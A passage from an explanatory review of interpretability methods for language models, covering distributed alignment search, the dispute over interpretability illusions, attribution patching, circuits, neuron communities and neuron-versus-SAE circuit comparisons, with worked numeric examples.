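and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. On the base input (0, 1), the hidden vector is (−0.34, 0.94). On the source input (1, 1), it is (0.60, 1.28). Suppose the researcher guesses that h₁ holds the first input. Patching it from source to base should then give "true", since both inputs would be 1. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If the researcher first undoes the 20-degree rotation, the coordinates are the two inputs themselves, and swapping the first gives the right answer.

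In a larger network nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it. For each pair of inputs, the proposed algorithm determines what the model should answer after the swap. Training adjusts R to make that answer more likely and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new inputs that produce the predicted answer. In the original method the researcher chooses the number of dimensions, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn it during training.

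Even a perfect score with DAS does not show exactly what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on two tasks. In the first, a small network decides whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. DAS found separate subspaces for whether each pair matches, which the researchers could not break down into representations of the individual objects. In the second, a fine-tuned language model decides whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent the relation between the two words but consisted of separate representations of each word.

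A successful swap is evidence that a subspace carries a variable in one task, but it does not show that the subspace is specialized, because the model may also use it for other tasks. To establish a double dissociation, the experimenter would also have to intervene on that subspace during the other tasks and on a second subspace during all the tasks.

### Swaps that open an unused pathway

A successful swap can also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

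h = (x, 0, x), with output y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose an experimenter swaps activations along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third unit. The base input is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along v with the source's gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the third unit. The swap has this effect because the first unit varies with the input and the second affects the output, although neither normally carries the signal from input to output.

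Lesions have the same problem as swaps. Removing the component of (1, 0, 1) along v gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes 2·(−0.5) + 1 = 0. A lesion along v would abolish the network's function and make the direction look essential.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them, mentioned again by name, gives something to the other. The model should continue with the name that appeared only once. Earlier work on how the model does this found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first, searching separately among the hidden neurons of this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8.

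The table shows how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong name each swap removed, on average. A figure above 100 per cent means the wrong name took the lead.

| What they swapped | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
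| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the MLP, the disconnected part is whatever the second matrix maps to zero. That matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity cannot affect its output. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever the three attention heads mainly responsible for the answer do not read.

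Swapping all the MLP neurons does not reduce the correct name's lead over the wrong name, but swapping a single direction among them removes nearly half of it. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It is also close to the direction those attention heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

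Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found one with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is the strongest evidence that such directions can mislead, because a random layer cannot have learned to represent the order of names.

### The reply to Makelov and later safeguards

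Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the toy network, the faithful direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping 5 into 1 then gives only 1.8, so the faithful direction would count as an illusion by this check.

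This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, makes the swap give 5, so the faithful direction passes, contrary to Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction v also passes, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, and both are reduced to it. The toy network is therefore too small for this check to distinguish them. The check can be informative in GPT-2 Small, where up to 768 dimensions are connected.

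Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they see as a failure to find anything. Their own studies often reach much higher accuracy, such as around 85 per cent on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task like this, so a consistent shift from one of them matters even if it rarely flips the answer. Their experiments on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL address the objection more directly, because learned directions there did change the model's answers, for instance about which city a landmark is in. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part.

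The dispute is partly about what an intervention should explain. Wu and colleagues are right that the swaps reveal how a network can respond, but a claim of functional specialization concerns what the network depends on when it runs normally. A pathway that only an intervention opens is not evidence for that claim. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, through which all information at a token position has to pass, and tracing which components write to and read from them.

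This problem is less likely to affect the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues, for two reasons. First, their hidden state is a similar bottleneck, since it carries everything from one step to the next. Second, the training objective rewards a subspace for containing the answers in normal activations, whereas DAS rewards it for changing the output after an intervention. Neither reason rules out an unused pathway, because the toy network shows that a lesion can activate one too.

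*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one case of a more general problem, which is that interventions create activations the model would never produce. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Activation patching can therefore produce an unnatural activation even when every value it inserts comes from a natural one. The researchers measured this divergence in three common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstruction.

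A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour that the experiment does not measure. Whether it is harmful can also depend on the claim being tested, since a change that leaves the final answer intact may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

Grant and colleagues also cite Sutter and others, who argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align any algorithm with any network. This is a good reason to restrict the search to linear maps, as both DAS and the three tests of Saha and colleagues do.

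Grant and colleagues add a term to the training objective that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced this term for comparing two networks when the experimenter can intervene on only one. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced departures from natural activations without making the swaps less accurate. On synthetic tasks, a version applied only to the subspaces of interest also made swaps more accurate on inputs unlike those used in training. The term makes hidden pathways less likely to affect the result, but Grant and colleagues present it only as a first step.

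## Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

Sparse autoencoders and subspace methods replace a model's own units with fitted directions. Researchers can also keep the units and change how they select them. A contrast localizer picks the units that respond most differently to two conditions, so it can select a unit that has no influence on the model's answer. Attribution patching instead ranks units by their estimated effect on the answer. The main studies that use attribution patching to look for specialization apply it to MLP neurons.

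### Attribution patching

The method needs pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", for example, and "The key on the table" calls for "is". Call them the original and the alternative. Han and colleagues give each MLP neuron i the score

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation and L measures the model's preference for the right answer, here the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation. The product therefore estimates how much L would fall if an experimenter replaced the neuron's original activation with its alternative one.

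The following table applies the formula to four invented neurons:

| Neuron | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.48 |

Neuron B distinguishes the two nouns better than any other, but the choice of verb hardly depends on it, so its score is close to zero. Neuron C is the most active and affects the verb, but its activation is the same for both nouns, so it carries no information about which verb to use. Neuron D is active for singular nouns and lowers the model's score for "are". Its own score is high because it is inactive after "keys", which makes the model more likely to choose "are". A localizer that selects neurons by how much more strongly they respond to plural subjects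 would select B first and never select D.

Han and colleagues compute these scores only at the last token of the prompt, "table" in this example, and add them up over all the pairs in a task. If a neuron detects the plural at "keys", its activity there therefore doesn't count toward its score.

Attribution patching is faster than testing each neuron separately. It estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run, which computes the gradients. Separate tests would take one run of the model per neuron, and the models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons.

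The estimate can be wrong because it assumes L changes at a constant rate. Suppose a later neuron adds ReLU(z − 1) to L, and z is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative. The true change in L is 2. The gradient is 1 at the original activation, which gives an estimate of 3, and 0 at the alternative activation, which gives an estimate of 0. Averaging the gradient over all values from 0 to 3 gives 2/3, which gives the correct estimate of 2. Hanna and colleagues use a version of this averaging, called integrated gradients. Han and colleagues use a single gradient and check the selected neurons with ablations.

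### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues applied the method to 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks concern language, such as agreement and the plurals of invented words. Twenty concern formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine concern physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine concern social reasoning, such as how a person feels after losing a competition. Neuroscientists have yet to test many of these tasks in a scanner, so Han and colleagues call the links between tasks and networks well-motivated hypotheses.

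They studied six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They kept a pair of prompts only if the model answered both correctly, and a task only if the model did so at least 60 per cent of the time. For each task, they then selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest positive scores.

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In a model with 1.77 million MLP neurons, each task has about 1,770 selected neurons, so these averages correspond to about 400 shared neurons for two tasks in the same domain and about 100 for two tasks in different domains. Two random sets of this size would share about 2, so even tasks in different domains share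 about 50 times as many neurons as chance would produce.

When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 means identical groupings and about 0 means unrelated ones). The researchers set the number of groups to four, so the result is evidence for where the boundaries between domains fall, but not for how many domains there are. The selected neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early layers. The domains therefore do not occupy separate stretches of the network, unlike brain networks, which occupy separate tissue.

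To test what the neurons do, Han and colleagues selected them on one task and ablated them while the model performed another. Ablation reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results differ considerably between domains:

| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on own domain's tasks (points) | Loss on other domains' tasks (points) |
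|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The evidence is weaker for social reasoning, because the difference between social tasks and the others was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Ablating neurons from other domains also lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half the drop from ablating neurons from other social tasks.

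The overall average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the average to about 19 points. Some tasks are also closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three, or determiner agreement with regular nouns and with irregular nouns. High overlap between such tasks is expected and provides little evidence about the domain as a whole.

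### Misleading a neuron and removing it

Han and colleagues replaced each selected neuron's activation with its activation on the task's alternative prompt. In the agreement task, for example, the selected neurons receive their activations from "The key on the table" while the model processes "The keys on the table". This gives the model false information that pushes it towards "is", instead of removing information, so these accuracy losses do not measure how well the model would do without the neurons.

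The same choice makes small losses in other domains more likely, because swapping a neuron's activation has no effect when it is the same on both prompts. A neuron that responds only to grammatical number has the same activation on "132 − 129 =" as on its alternative, "130 − 129 =", so swapping it cannot show whether the model could still subtract without the neuron.

Mean and zero ablation do test this, and Han and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell of the table, the first number is the loss on tasks in the same domain and the second is the loss on tasks in other domains, in percentage points:

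| Domain | Swapped with alternative | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses are much smaller, but the pattern remains. Zeroing the language neurons lowers accuracy about twelve times as much on other language tasks as on the rest. This is the most convincing result in the study, because it comes from a lesion in the ordinary sense and the other domains serve as a control. If the selected neurons were outliers whose removal breaks the whole model, reasoning would have suffered too. For physical and social reasoning, however, removing the neurons lowers accuracy by less than four points even within the domain, so the model can evidently do most of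 these tasks without them.

Han and colleagues also tested free text by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. They zeroed 5 per cent of the neurons instead of 0.1 per cent, so that the effect would be visible in a single answer. Zeroing the language neurons introduced grammatical mistakes but left the physics correct, while zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons produced grammatical sentences with false conclusions. This is only one question, and lesions of that size are much less specific. In the same model, swapping 5 per cent of neurons lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 points across domains.

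### Controls for the wording of the prompts

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, such as words for objects and materials in physical tasks and words for people and feelings in social tasks. A model that represented only the topic of a prompt might therefore produce the same four groups.

Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, which compares sentences by meaning, reached a Rand index of 0.39, and the model's own token embeddings reached only 0.04. They also fitted a regression predicting the overlap between two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether the tasks share a domain. Sharing a domain still predicted more overlap with all four measures. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three simpler measures but only 0.14 with the sentence-meaning measure, so topic may account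 for a good part of the effect.

Their second control was GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It does well on the language tasks but usually gives the same answer to both prompts of a reasoning pair. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. When the researchers left out the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Since GPT-2 represents words about people and objects, this result suggests such words alone do not produce separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning.

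Because 0.1 per cent of GPT-2's MLP neurons is only 37, the overlap is noisy and the control is less decisive than it looks. A neuron's score is also hard to interpret if the model ignores the difference between the two prompts.

Neither control fully rules out overlap caused by similar answers. At the last token, some neurons raise the score of particular words, and tasks in one domain often have similar answers, such as numbers in arithmetic. Two tasks could therefore share neurons that favour digits without sharing any calculation. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats, including digits ("37") and words ("twenty-seven"), rely on the same neurons, which is evidence against this as a general explanation. A stricter control would compare tasks from different domains that have the same possible answers.

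### Circuits

Even if ablating a set of neurons impairs a task, those neurons may be only part of the mechanism that performs it. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for whole mechanisms. They describe a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer), MLPs, the input and the output. Each node is connected to every later node by an edge through the residual stream.

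A **circuit** for a task is a small part of this graph that suffices for the task when an experimenter ablates the rest. The measure of whether it suffices is its **faithfulness**. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit the activation from the alternative prompt. Faithfulness is then

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the intact model's performance, m_∅ its performance when every edge carries the alternative activation, and m_C its performance when only the circuit carries the original one.

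Suppose performance is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. The intact model scores 0.8 on "The keys on the cabinet", and the fully altered one scores −0.7. A circuit that scores 0.6 recovers 1.3 of the 1.5-point difference, so its faithfulness is about 0.87.

A circuit is **complete** if it contains every part that affects the task, including parts that lower the score of the right answer. A faithful circuit may be incomplete. If a circuit omits one part that raises the score of "are" by 0.2 and another that lowers it by 0.2, its faithfulness can still be 1. Hanna and colleagues therefore ranked edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect. Han and colleagues kept only neurons with positive scores and did not test whether those neurons suffice for a task.

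### Grammar circuits and the rest

Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks test what they call formal linguistic competence, the ability to get the form of language right. These tasks cover subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, category names ("Roses are a type of flower") and plurals of invented words. The other five test functional competence, the use of language to reason or convey knowledge, such as tracking objects in boxes or naming a country's capital. Han and colleagues use "formal" differently, and their formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, would count as functional here.

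The circuit for each task was the smallest set of top-ranked edges with a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. On average, circuits ranged from 0.7 per cent of the model's edges for subject-verb agreement to 3 per cent for naming the colour of an object.

The median overlap between two of the five formal tasks' circuits was only 15 per cent, though they should overlap heavily if these models had a single language network. The median was 11 per cent both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional one. The largest overlap, 43 per cent, was between the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

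To test whether formal and functional circuits overlap because the model has to read the functional tasks before it can solve them, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks with almost no language, simple arithmetic and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 9 per cent on average. Every circuit included every MLP, and many of the edges common to all circuits were connections between MLPs throughout the model. Excluding these common edges cut the circuits' size by half or more, but reduced the median overlap only from 11 to 10 per cent.

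The result was different when they measured how well a circuit for one task performs another, which they call cross-task faithfulness. The table gives the medians:

| Circuit and task | Median faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Formal circuit on another formal task | 0.11 |
| Functional circuit on another functional task | 0.14 |
| Across the two groups, in the two directions | 0.01 and 0.05 |

Grouping the tasks by this measure put all five formal tasks together, apart from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues analyzed whole components, or single coordinates of the components' outputs, instead of edges. In the version of the study published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, they conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms, although no single set of edges serves them all.

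A faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the performance on another formal task. The score may be low partly because the test is strict. Suppose agreement and pronoun choice each depend on three steps in sequence and share two of them. The agreement circuit would recover none of the performance on pronoun choice because it lacks the third step, even though it contains two-thirds of the mechanism.

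Transfer can also be high when overlap is low. If two circuits have ten edges each and share two, their overlap is 2/18, or 11 per cent. If those two edges account for most of the second task's performance, the first circuit will still do the second task well. Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness because overlap gives trivial and crucial edges equal weight.

### Why the two studies differ

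Han and colleagues report a modular organization like the brain's, while Hanna and colleagues found no unified region for language. The numbers behind these conclusions differ in an unexpected place:

| | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | MLP neurons, at the last token | Edges between components |
| Selection | Top 0.1 per cent | Enough for 85 per cent faithfulness |
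| Models | Six instruction-tuned models, 24 to 123 billion parameters | Five base models, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
| Overlap between language tasks | 9.9% (mean) | 15% (median) |
| Overlap between language tasks and others | 1.0% (mean) | 11% (median) |

The two studies disagree because language tasks overlap with everything else about ten times as much in the second study as in the first. Language tasks overlap with each other no more in the first study than in the second.

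Edges can produce this difference even if the two tasks use separate neurons. Suppose agreement uses 50 neurons in the MLP of block 20 and addition uses 50 others in the same MLP. If both groups send their output to the MLP of block 25, the tasks share an edge but no neurons. This could be common, since every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found includes every MLP. Their analysis of single coordinates does not show whether the tasks share neurons, because it examined coordinates of the components' outputs, not MLP neurons.

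The overlap also depends on how many parts are selected. When Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger sets of neurons, the gap between domains narrowed. With the top 5 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, close to the 15 and 11 per cent for circuits. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random sets of 5 per cent would overlap by only 2.6 per cent. Domains therefore seem to differ most in their few most influential neurons and to share many of the weaker ones. A circuit that must recover 85 per cent of performance also has to include weaker parts. The similar figures may be a coincidence, since edges and neurons are very different parts, but they suggest that the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

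The choice of tasks explains less about the language results, because Han and colleagues took two of their eight language tasks from Hanna and colleagues, and both studies include subject-verb agreement and words like "ever". The choice matters more for the functional tasks, because Han and colleagues object that "functional" combines abilities that depend on different brain networks. If so, functional circuits should not overlap much with one another. Consistent with this view, the functional circuits contain a smaller group, for three tasks that involve keeping track of a situation, with an average overlap of 27 per cent.

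Model size could also contribute, but the evidence is weak. Among the large models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains does not rise with size. The ratio is 3.5 at both 24 and 70 billion parameters, and it peaks at 5.9 in one of the 32-billion-parameter models. Ranking the MLP neurons of Llama 3 8B on the tasks used by Hanna and colleagues would separate the effect of the type of component from the effect of the model.

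### Neuron communities

Both studies begin with tasks that people have defined, so they can only find divisions between those tasks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead first looked for groups of neurons that are repeatedly important together in ordinary text, then asked what each group does.

They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by

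|h × ∂ log p/∂h|,

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. This is attribution patching with zero in place of the alternative activation, so it needs no second prompt. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

Next they connected pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than chance would predict. For example, if two neurons are each on the list for one prompt in 1,000, they should appear together by chance on about 10 of the 10 million prompts. A count of 40 would be more than nine standard deviations above that, which is enough to connect them. An algorithm then divided the network into densely connected groups, which the researchers call communities.

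They tested each community of up to 128 neurons on new prompts, by setting activations to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions. A community passed on a prompt if three conditions held for some set of its layers:

1. Removing the community's neurons from those layers changes the prediction substantially.
2. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons from those layers also does so.
3. Keeping the community and removing the other MLP neurons from those layers leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

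In the second and third tests, they always kept a few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

Their main example is a community of six neurons in six layers that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how much removing neurons changed the model's predictions. The median was 4.99 when they removed the six neurons. It was 0.053 when they kept those six and four of the neurons that are always important, and removed the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers.

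No single neuron in the community is essential, however. Removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six. The strongest neuron can produce most of the community's effect alone, but two others can largely replace it. In a community that copies names from earlier in a text, by contrast, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

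Thousands of communities passed these tests, and together they cover 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. A prompt counts as covered if a community accounts for the contribution of the MLP neurons in just one layer, so this does not mean that a few neurons explain a tenth of the model's predictions. Coverage falls to 3.3 per cent for communities that account for this contribution in at least twelve layers. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, and the shuffled communities still covered about 3 per cent.

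They also repeated the search on a million prompts with different ways of scoring neurons. Their score covered 9.9 per cent of prompts, while three scores based only on activation covered between 2.5 and 2.7 per cent, slightly less than the shuffled communities. This is strong evidence that choosing the most active neurons is a poor way to find the ones that determine a prediction. It does not directly test contrast localizers, which rank units by how much their activation differs between conditions rather than by how active they are.

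Most of the behaviours that depend on so few neurons are narrow. According to an automated classification, 42 per cent of communities complete common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20 per cent lower the probability of a particular word. Grammar accounts for only 3 per cent of communities, but these cover 15 per cent of the prompts that the classified communities explain. Retrieval and computation together make up about 4 per cent, including a community of eight neurons for addition and one of 42 for multiplication and division.

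These groups do not correspond neatly to domains such as language or formal reasoning, because a neuron that adds may appear in several domains whose tasks require addition. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work that found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that are used both for addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Their own score identified between 61 and 93 per cent of the relevant neurons for each type of question.

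The method will miss behaviours that depend on many neurons or on several token positions. Shilov and colleagues warn that a behaviour may have a community that their search did not find, so true coverage could be higher than the figures they report.

### Whether each neuron has one function

Han and colleagues show that the sets of most influential neurons differ between domains. This is weaker than showing that a model has language neurons and arithmetic neurons, because a set can be specialized even if many of its members also do other things.

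Some of the apparent exclusivity comes from the cutoff. Suppose a neuron ranks 1,000th for agreement and 3,000th for addition, out of 1.77 million. It is among the top 0.2 per cent for both tasks, but a cutoff at 0.1 per cent counts it for agreement only. The growing overlap in larger sets suggests that many neurons rank just below the cutoff for other tasks. A neuron might also contribute to something that none of the 46 tasks tests, such as formatting dates or writing French.

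Most of the selected neurons also do not serve a domain as a whole. Two tasks in the same domain have an overlap of 12.9 per cent, which means they share about 23 per cent of their top neurons. Some of the other 77 per cent may be specific to one task, and others may have been selected by chance. Selecting neurons separately on two halves of a task's examples, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did for their grammar units, would show how much of the mismatch is noise.

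Han and colleagues found that language tasks share few of their most influential neurons with tasks in other domains, so the MLP neurons of these models must align at least partly with the division between language and other domains. If agreement and addition lay along perpendicular directions that each depended equally on the same neurons, as in the earlier example with two rotated units, attribution patching would select the same neurons for both.

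Researchers cannot use neuron communities to determine how many functions a single neuron has, because the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community each time it divides the network. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms and propose allowing communities to overlap. Researchers could then count the unrelated behaviours each neuron supports.

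## Neurons, features and subspaces scored on the same tasks

Han and colleagues ranked MLP neurons, Andrylie and colleagues selected SAE features, and Saha and colleagues fitted subspaces. They used different models and tasks, so their results cannot show which kind of unit best separates a model's functions. To find out, researchers have to test several kinds of unit on the same model and task, and even then the result can mislead if something besides the kind of unit differs.

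### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose 100 SAE features are enough to reproduce a model's choice between "is" and "are", while the same result takes 10,000 neurons. The features may be better units, but other explanations are possible.

The "neurons" may come from an unfavourable site in the network. For example, a signal carried by three MLP neurons can be spread over all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output, so a researcher using those coordinates will need many of them to recover the signal.

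The counts may not be comparable either. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, while an SAE dictionary for the same layer may have 32,768 features, so there are more candidates to search. Subspaces can be fitted much more freely than either, since a ten-dimensional subspace of the residual stream has 10 × (4,096 − 10) = 40,860 free parameters, whereas choosing ten coordinates of the stream involves no fitting beyond the choice itself.

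A method that learns its directions from labelled examples of a task has an advantage on that task over a dictionary trained on general text. The attribution method also affects the comparison, because a noisy score ranks some irrelevant units above relevant ones, so the experimenter has to keep more units to include the relevant ones.

The score for SAE features can depend on how the experiment treats the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the experiment always preserves this error, information in the error may produce the correct answer, which will then be wrongly attributed to the features. Always deleting the error may make the features look worse than they are.

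### Agreement circuits made of neurons

Researchers who trace circuits have often used SAE features because they believed single neurons were too hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE features and tested them on a subject-verb agreement benchmark. Arora and colleagues used the same benchmark to challenge the belief that circuits made of neurons must be much larger than those made of SAE features. They point out that earlier comparisons represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP output.

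The benchmark has four sentence templates. In the simplest, "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". The others add a second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each template, Arora and colleagues scored the candidate units of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs.

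They kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit and set the others of the same kind to their average values. They then measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that the circuit recovers. To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit and kept the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, since ablating it should leave none of the preference.

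The SAE features came from Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for this model's MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream. Each dictionary has eight times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates. A dictionary's reconstruction error could also be part of the circuit if its attribution score was high enough.

Using MLP neurons instead of MLP outputs shrank circuits a hundredfold, which removed most of the apparent advantage of SAE features. Attribution scores also varied more among MLP neurons than among MLP output coordinates, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. The top neurons came from many layers, while the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

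### Integrated gradients

SAE features still needed somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when Arora and colleagues scored both with integrated gradients. This refinement of attribution patching averages the gradient over the path between a unit's original activation v and its value v′ on the altered sentence:

score = (v − v′) × ∫₀¹ g(v′ + α(v − v′)) dα,

where g is the gradient of the model's preference for the right verb with respect to the unit.

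In practice, the experimenter has to approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. In the earlier example, a neuron adds ReLU(z − 1) to the preference, and z is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, so the true effect is 2. With ten steps, the method evaluates the gradient at z = 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 0 at the first three points and 1 at the other seven, so the estimate is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

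The error is small here, but a deep network has many such kinks in sequence. Arora and colleagues cite work showing that integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models. The method is also slow because each step needs its own backward pass.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward run. Jafari and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at the same time. It computes the gradients in a simplified copy of the model, in which three nonlinear operations become linear:

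- Normalization divides the stream by its root mean square. RelP treats this divisor as a constant, fixed at its value on the current prompt.
- Attention adds up information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the input. RelP fixes the weights.
- The function SiLU in Llama's MLPs multiplies a number x by σ(x), which lies between 0 and 1. RelP fixes σ(x).

The last change shows why this can help. At x = 2, σ(x) is about 0.88, so SiLU outputs 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output it should account for. Holding σ(x) fixed makes the gradient 0.88, and the product then equals the output.

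As a fourth change, RelP halves the gradients through each of two numbers that are multiplied together. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of a SiLU output and a second number, both computed from the same stream. If they are 1.76 and 3, the activation is 5.28. Tracing the activation back through each number gives a contribution of 5.28, so without halving, the contributions add up to twice the true total. With halving, the contributions in each layer add up to the same total.

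The scores are still approximate when the experimenter replaces one activation with another. If x changes from 2 to −1, the output of SiLU falls by 2.03, but the RelP estimate is 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. Arora and colleagues therefore used the simplified copy only to choose the units, and ran the ablations in the original model.

### How small the circuits become

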